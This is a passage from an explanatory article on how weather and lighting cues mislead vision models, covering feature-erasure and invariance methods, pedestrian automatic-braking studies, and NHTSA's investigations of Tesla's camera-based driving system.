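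Each round of training starts with a step that reduces these penalties, followed by an ordinary step. If too many pairs still get two different answers, the ordinary step shrinks to a fraction of the first step's size.

When the waterbird training images included no birds on the wrong background, 124 pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 86.3%. Forty pairs were enough for 83.9%, and 1,208 pairs reached only 87.0%. The comparison within each pair probably contributes to the gain, though this is hard to judge across two different studies. The pairs contain birds on the wrong background, which might have helped as ordinary training images, but Roder and Schweighofer's network had 240 such images and scored 74.9%.

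The method did less well on portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading feature was gender. It raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 74.7%, while Group DRO, which was given the group labels, reached 88.9%. Surner and colleagues made the portrait pairs with an image editor. They attribute the weaker result to the editor's artefacts and to the difficulty of changing a person's apparent gender without changing the hair.

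Weather is more like the portrait example than the bird example, because a change of light also changes how the object looks. If darkness hides a pedestrian's legs in the night image of a day-night pair, training the network to respond identically to both images may teach it to ignore legs by day. Pairs are safer when a human viewer can still make out the object in both images.

### Planting a cue to test a remedy

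Engineers rarely know how much a model relies on a natural cue, so they can't easily tell whether a remedy worked. They can instead plant a cue of known strength, then compare the remedy with ordinary training, both with and without the cue. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) did this in *AutoFocus-IL* for networks that learn to drive or move a robot arm by imitating an expert. Their remedy uses a vision-language model to pick out the objects that matter in each scene, then penalises the network for responding to other parts of the image.

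For the robot arm, the planted cue was a set of irrelevant objects in the background. The table gives successes in ten attempts:

| Task | Ordinary imitation | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a carrot | 5 | 7 |
| Lift a carrot, cue planted | 1 | 7 |
| Pull a pot | 2 | 8 |
| Pull a pot, cue planted | 0 | 6 |

The remedy gained two successes on the ordinary carrot task and six on the version with the planted cue, so about four of the six came from resisting the cue. On the pot task it gained six with or without the planted cue, which suggests a general improvement. But ordinary imitation had only two successes on that task that the cue could have eliminated, so the test had little room to show a benefit from resisting it.

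In a driving simulator, Gong and colleagues drew icons on each frame that showed the expert's previous action, such as a red circle for braking. With the remedy, adding the icons lowered the network's driving score from 62.4 to 44.7 on familiar routes and from 30.2 to 26.8 on new ones. The network still beat ordinary imitation throughout, but the 18-point drop on familiar routes means the icons still misled it.

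The same design would work for weather. A tester could darken 90% of the images of one class and 10% of the images of other classes, apply a remedy, and test on images where the darkening is random. This particular remedy would probably fail, because it trains the network to focus on the objects, and the darkening covers them too.

### Erasing the weather from the features

A more drastic remedy tries to remove the conditions from the network's internal description of the image. Wu, Suresh and colleagues (2019), in *Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, did this for drones with their Nuisance Disentangled Feature Transform (NDFT). One part of the network turns the image into features, a second part detects vehicles from those features, and a third, the reader, tries to work out the altitude, camera angle and weather from them. The first two parts train together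 to minimise

detection error − γ × reading error,

while the reader trains to minimise its own reading error. The features therefore improve when they help the detector and defeat the reader, and γ sets how much the second aim counts.

Rewarding large reading errors made training unstable, so Wu and colleagues rewarded uncertainty instead. The features score best when the reader assigns 50% to day and 50% to night. The reader's uncertainty is informative only if the reader is strong, so they retrained it whenever its accuracy on the current training images fell to 90% or below. The reader repeatedly recovered, which suggests that the features still carried a good deal of information about the conditions, unless it was memorising images.

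UAVDT supplied the test, with cars, lorries and buses merged into one class. "Weather" here meant only day or night, because there were too few foggy images. The scores are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.7:

| Removed from the features | Overall | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.64 | 45.63 | 52.14 |
| Altitude | 45.92 | 47.32 | 45.82 |
| Camera angle | 46.16 | 45.30 | 56.70 |
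| Day or night | 46.62 | 45.18 | 59.66 |
| All three | 47.91 | 45.91 | 64.16 |

The night score evidently varies by several points for reasons unrelated to light. Removing only the camera angle raised it by 4.6 points, and removing only the altitude lowered it by 6.3, so the 7.5-point gain from removing day and night is weaker evidence than it looks. The overall gains from removing a single condition also come from the best of four settings of γ. For day and night, the other three settings all scored below the original detector, and the strongest removal scored 43.60.

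As a sensible control, Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of γ, so that the features helped the reader. Overall precision was then 45.69, almost the same as with no reader, so the extra labels alone did not produce the gain. They also ran a more convincing test on different data, keeping the features learned from UAVDT and retraining only the final layer on VisDrone. This scored 79.5 on vehicles, against 75.3 without the removal. The result is consistent with a network that had relied on UAVDT's particular conditions, but it could equally be that features shared across conditions work better on unfamiliar images. It also does not show how much of the gain came from light.

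Later detectors have beaten these scores, some by doing the opposite. Kiefer and colleagues gave a network separate final layers for different conditions and used the drone's sensors to choose between them. Separate layers for each camera angle scored 48.6, against 47.9 for NDFT with the same underlying network. With a stronger network, their best result was 50.4, below the 52.0 that Wu and colleagues had already reported.

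Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Language-guided Learning for Object Detection Tackling Multiple Variations in Aerial Images*, started from a newer detector that scored 52.8 with no special treatment. Training it to describe the weather, camera angle and altitude in words raised the score to 55.4, and their full method reached 58.6 with a larger network. The full method scored 75.6 at night and 65.8 by day, but only 37.2 in fog, which the 2019 study left out.

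A detector can therefore improve either by representing the weather or by discarding information about it. Results on UAVDT can't show which is safer, because its test videos probably share many of the training videos' accidental patterns. A network that represents whether it is night can use that information to adjust to dim headlights or to guess how many vehicles to expect. Distinguishing these uses would require a test in which lighting and vehicle numbers are not linked.

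### When the label really depends on the weather

The main objection to erasing the weather is that weather can be real evidence, and removing it can also damage the evidence from the object. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017) distinguished cases where the label and the unwanted attribute are independent from cases where they are dependent. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, proved that when the two are dependent and the image fully determines the label, no features can be both free of the attribute and as accurate as possible.

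Features that identify the label perfectly can also be used to predict anything the label predicts. In the thousand photographs, anyone who knows which ones show a tank can guess the weather correctly 90% of the time. The network has to become worse at recognising tanks to bring the accuracy of weather guesses based on its features down to 50%.

An invented example shows both drawbacks. A camera system has to classify 500 shiny patches of road in autumn and 500 in winter as ice or water. Ten of the autumn patches and 400 of the winter patches are ice. Classifying the patches by appearance alone gives the right answer 90% of the time.

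| What the classifier uses | Autumn ice found | Autumn water recognised | Winter ice found | Winter water recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance and season | 0 of 10 | 490 of 490 | 360 of 400 | 90 of 100 | 94% |
| Appearance only | 9 of 10 | 441 of 490 | 360 of 400 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Features with no trace of season | 9 of 10 | 441 of 490 | 56 of 400 | 98 of 100 | 60% |

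Ignoring the season lowers accuracy by four points. Removing all information about it lowers accuracy by 34 points, because the classifier must then predict "ice" equally often in autumn and winter, although ice is forty times as common in winter. The bottom row shows the highest accuracy possible under that constraint, while predicting "water" every time would score 59%. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a worse case, in which forcing the features to match across two conditions limits accuracy to 20% or less on a problem that ordinary training solves.

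Akuzawa and colleagues propose limiting the erasure. When the image fully determines the label, erasure can safely continue only until the features predict the condition as well as the label does. Their method trains the features until the reader's guesses match that level instead of chance, and it beat full erasure on one synthetic and three real datasets. Someone who knew only which patches were ice could guess the season correctly for 890 of the 1,000, so similar accuracy from the reader is not evidence of a shortcut. Crossing the data first also avoids the conflict, because the label then gives no information about the season.

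Ignoring the season lowers accuracy by four points, because it adds 49 false alarms in autumn while catching nine more patches of ice. It is still the better choice if missing ice is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely for a car at speed. It is also better where the relationship between season and ice may change. On a mountain road where half the autumn patches are ice, the classifier that uses the season would still label every autumn patch as water and be right about half of them, while the one that uses only appearance would stay at 90%. There is less reason to ignore the season when mapping crops, because farmers in one region mostly keep to the same calendar.

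A designer can also add the season afterwards, outside the classifier, as with the figure for pedestrians at three in the morning. An ice-like appearance multiplies the odds of ice by nine. On the original roads in autumn, the odds start at 10/490 and rise to about 0.18, so the answer is "water". On the mountain road, they start at 1 and rise to 9, so the answer is "ice".

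## Track tests, crash records and defect investigations

An engineer who wants to handle the season separately from the classifier, as in the ice example, needs the model and its training data, and carmakers rarely publish either. Outsiders learn how weather and light affect perception in cars on the road mostly from crash reports, track tests and safety regulators' files.

### Pedestrian braking on lit and unlit roads

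Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has studied whether AEB that detects pedestrians prevents crashes. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars with and without the system among models that offered it as an option. According to MotorBiscuit, the study used about 1,500 police-reported crashes of 2017–2020 vehicles and accounted for the drivers' age and sex.

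Cicchino used two methods. One counts pedestrian crashes per insured car per year. The other allows for the possibility that some owners simply drive more, by comparing pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect. Suppose cars with the system had 146 pedestrian crashes and 2,000 of the other type, while cars without it had 100 and 1,000. Then

(146 / 2,000) / (100 / 1,000) = 0.73,

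a reduction of 27%, even though the equipped cars hit more pedestrians in total.

The real overall reduction was also 27%, as IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports. Streetsblog USA (2022) gives the figures by light and speed:

| Condition | Pedestrian crashes with the system |
|---|---|
| All conditions | 27% fewer |
| Daylight | 32% fewer |
| After dark, street lighting | 33% fewer |
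| After dark, no street lighting | no difference |
| Speed limit above 50 mph | no reduction |

The system worked as well on lit roads after dark as it did by day. If the detectors had learned to associate a dark sky with the absence of pedestrians, they should have lost some of their benefit on lit roads too. This is evidence against that shortcut, but not against one that depends on how dark the road itself looks.

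The finding of "no difference" on unlit roads is imprecise. If the system prevented about a third of crashes on lit roads and none on unlit ones, an overall reduction of 27% implies that about a sixth of the crashes, or some 250 of the 1,500, happened on unlit roads. With so few crashes, a true reduction of up to about a fifth could easily go undetected. The system probably helped much less on unlit roads than on lit ones, but it may still have prevented some crashes there.

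Speed may explain part of the gap. In their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), note that more than a third of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark without street lighting. A sixth of the crashes and a third of the deaths suggests that cars hit people at higher speeds on those roads. The distance a car needs to stop, once it brakes, is

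distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration).

At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car brakes to a stop in about 8 metres from 40 km/h and 31 metres from 80 km/h (50 mph). At the higher speed, the detector has to recognise the pedestrian about four times as far away, where low-beam headlights also light the person less well.

The smaller number of pedestrians at night does not distort these results much, because the study compared cars with and without the system under the same light. It would matter more if owners of equipped cars drove on unlit roads more or less often than other owners. A larger limitation is that police reports record only collisions, so they leave out cases where a car brakes unnecessarily and hits nothing. Researchers cannot tell from missed pedestrians alone whether darkness hid them or the system had learned to expect empty roads at night.

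### Reflective clothing at night

On a test track, testers can change the light while keeping the speed and the pedestrian the same. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that systems still did substantially worse in the dark when IIHS developed its night rating, so the speed of traffic on unlit roads cannot fully explain their poorer performance at night.

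In a later IIHS experiment, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore four different outfits, which The Drive lists as plain black, plain white, one made of reflective material and one with reflective patches. The lighting ranged from darkness to 20 lux, the level required at pedestrian crossings.

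Reflective safety clothing sends light back towards its source, so it shines in a driver's headlights. But road.cc reports that one of the systems did not slow down at all for reflective clothing, and that the Mazda did not stop for the dummy with reflective strips. Carsales reports that some systems did worse with the strips than with all-black clothing.

Too little light cannot explain that, because the strips return far more light to the car than black cloth does. The strips may have overexposed the image and hidden the dummy's outline, which would still be signal loss. Or the outfit may have been unfamiliar to the systems. The dummies in IIHS's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to AutoInformed, and the Forester had earned the top night rating in that test and the CR-V the second-highest. A manufacturer that tuned its system for that test had no particular reason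 to include reflective strips.

A learned shortcut could also explain the misses. Most things that brightly reflect a car's headlights are signs, posts, cones and number plates, so a network could learn that a reflective band is not part of a person. Engineers might instead have written a rule that ignores such reflections to prevent false alarms, which would cause the same misses without a learned shortcut.

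Among cars on sale, this is the closest case to an unexpected lighting cue, but showing that it is one would take several more steps. A tester would first check the images from the car's own camera. If a person can easily see the dummy in them, overexposure is an unlikely cause. The tester could then attach the same amount of reflective material to the dummy in irregular shapes not found on signs or barriers. A system that fails on any unfamiliar outfit should still miss the dummy, whereas one that mistakes reflective bands for signs or barriers should detect it more often.

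The decisive test would need the manufacturer's engineers. They could count how often reflective patches in the training images belong to people, then weaken the link between such patches and other objects by painting out some of the signs and posts and retraining the network. If the retrained network detected the dummy in reflective strips more often, unfamiliarity with reflective clothing could not explain the gain, because the network would have seen no additional people wearing it. A second network, retrained with the same amount of painting elsewhere in the images, would serve as the control.

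The experiment covered three cars at one speed, so it can't show how common the fault is. It does show that a car with a good rating in darkness may not perform as well when the pedestrian wears different clothes. This matters for road workers, who wear reflective strips because they expect drivers to notice them.

### The American night test

In March 2022, IIHS and HLDI asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require automatic braking for pedestrians that works in all light conditions. NHTSA issued such a rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in 2024. It requires new cars and light trucks to brake in time to avoid touching a pedestrian dummy, both in daylight and in darkness, with low beams and with high beams. As issued, the rule gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group,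 challenged it in court in January 2025.

The dummy is always present in a track test like this, so the test penalises a detector that has learned to associate darkness with empty roads as much as one that cannot see in the dark. The regulator can require the car to stop without knowing why it failed to. But a manufacturer could pass by making the system brake more readily at night, which would cause more false alarms. The rule's two false-alarm tests, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between parked vehicles, do not check whether it brakes for things it mistakes for pedestrians.

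### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's longest public file on cameras and visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The agency opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. A Tesla killed a pedestrian in one of them. The agency estimated that 2,410,002 vehicles had the system.

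On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a required step before it can seek a recall. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with six more incidents under review. The vehicle count grew at least partly because the case now covers models up to 2026. The summary table lists two injury crashes but only one injury, so it may count the fatal crash as one of the two.

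In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By 2026 it was a failure to detect that the cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. Tesla added software for this purpose, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

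In these findings, the camera loses its signal and the system fails to detect the loss. The failures could involve a shortcut, but they can be explained without one, because glare and dust can hide a car from a camera whatever the network has learned. Darkness plays little part in the findings because the agency defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and it counts headlights as a remedy for darkness and wipers as a remedy for ordinary rain.

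We also cannot estimate from nine crashes how much fog or glare raises the risk, because nobody has published how far these cars drive in either. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla began updating the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters when the agency upgraded the case, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

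The company has also said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting removes the effect of glare, according to the NHTSA document closing the first stage. The technique could help where the sensor captures detail that later processing discards. It could not reveal a vehicle if dust keeps the vehicle's light from reaching the camera, or if the vehicle is in a part of the image where the sensor has already reached its maximum reading.

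### What the agency asked for

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, several of which come close to an audit for shortcuts. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how large the training, validation and test sets were for two versions of the degradation detector, and how many images in each set show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for the detector's hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, its thresholds, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers it.

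From those numbers, the agency could tell whether a condition was rare in training, but not whether it predicted the label. For that, it would need the count of "degraded" and normal images within each condition, as in the table of groups for the tank photographs. The agency also does not explicitly ask Tesla to split the detector's hits and errors by condition. Without that split, it could see a high overall hit rate and not know that the detector missed most cases of glare.

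Request 7 requires Tesla to sort reduced-visibility conditions into those the system recognises and drives through, those that make it hand over to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. This resembles the approach of ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". The standard covers hazards that arise when no part is broken but the design is not good enough for some situation. Engineers list triggering conditions, the circumstances that can set off dangerous behaviour, such as a low sun directly behind a stopped lorry. They then work out what the car would do in each, test it, and search for conditions not yet on the list.

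The method works well for glare and fog, but it works for shortcuts only if its list of triggers includes combinations of condition and object. For example, the ice classifier that relied on the season failed on ice in autumn, though neither ice nor autumn would have looked like a trigger by itself.

The agency also asks Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If these changes made the alert easier to overlook, a better detector might not have helped the driver much.

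Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including the crash details and the "Radar Saves Us" material. Answers to the questions about training images and about conditions the system cannot recognise were still due on 12 August.

Outsiders may see little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of an earlier response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), the agency has no public version of a further response from 2025. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that, in a separate case brought by the *Washington Post*, a federal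 judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software version data qualify as confidential. Without the software version, researchers cannot tell whether the crashes happened before or after an update.

### Braking for shadows

Another Tesla investigation recorded some of the false alarms that crash records leave out. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers "phantom braking", in which cars slowed sharply on fast roads with nothing ahead of them. The inquiry included 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, and the agency counted 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The agency identified no collisions and closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but it did not rule out a defect.

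Many of the complaints described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. This is the closest thing to evidence of a lighting cue in an official file, but it relies on drivers' recollections, and sunshine is common. Suppose 80% of the incidents happened in sun and shadow. If 80% of fast-road driving also happens in those conditions, the rate of false braking was the same there as elsewhere. If only 40% does, the rate was six times as high: (80/40) / (20/60) = 6. The agency's closing document gives neither percentage.

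NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Radar would help distinguish shadows from obstacles because shadows don't reflect its signal. The network might have learned a shortcut, treating a dark patch across the lane as a sign of a vehicle because vehicles in daylight nearly always have one beneath them. But a hard-edged shadow might also look like an obstacle to a network that had not learned that link, and the agency did not establish a cause.

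Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity had affected the number of complaints, so part of the fall may be due to declining interest. Tesla also released updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. If an update only made the car less likely to brake, it would have reduced false alarms but increased misses. Request 16 in the July letter covers this trade-off in poor visibility for every relevant update since April 2023, and Tesla was given until September to answer it.

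Anyone with a car and a test track could check the role of shadows without Tesla's data. On a sunny day, the tester would stand a large screen beside the track so that its shadow falls across the lane, drive through the shadow repeatedly, then lay the screen flat and repeat the drives. If the car brakes only when the shadow is there, the shadow is causing the false alarm. Driving over a dark mat of the same size on an overcast day would show whether any dark patch has the same effect.
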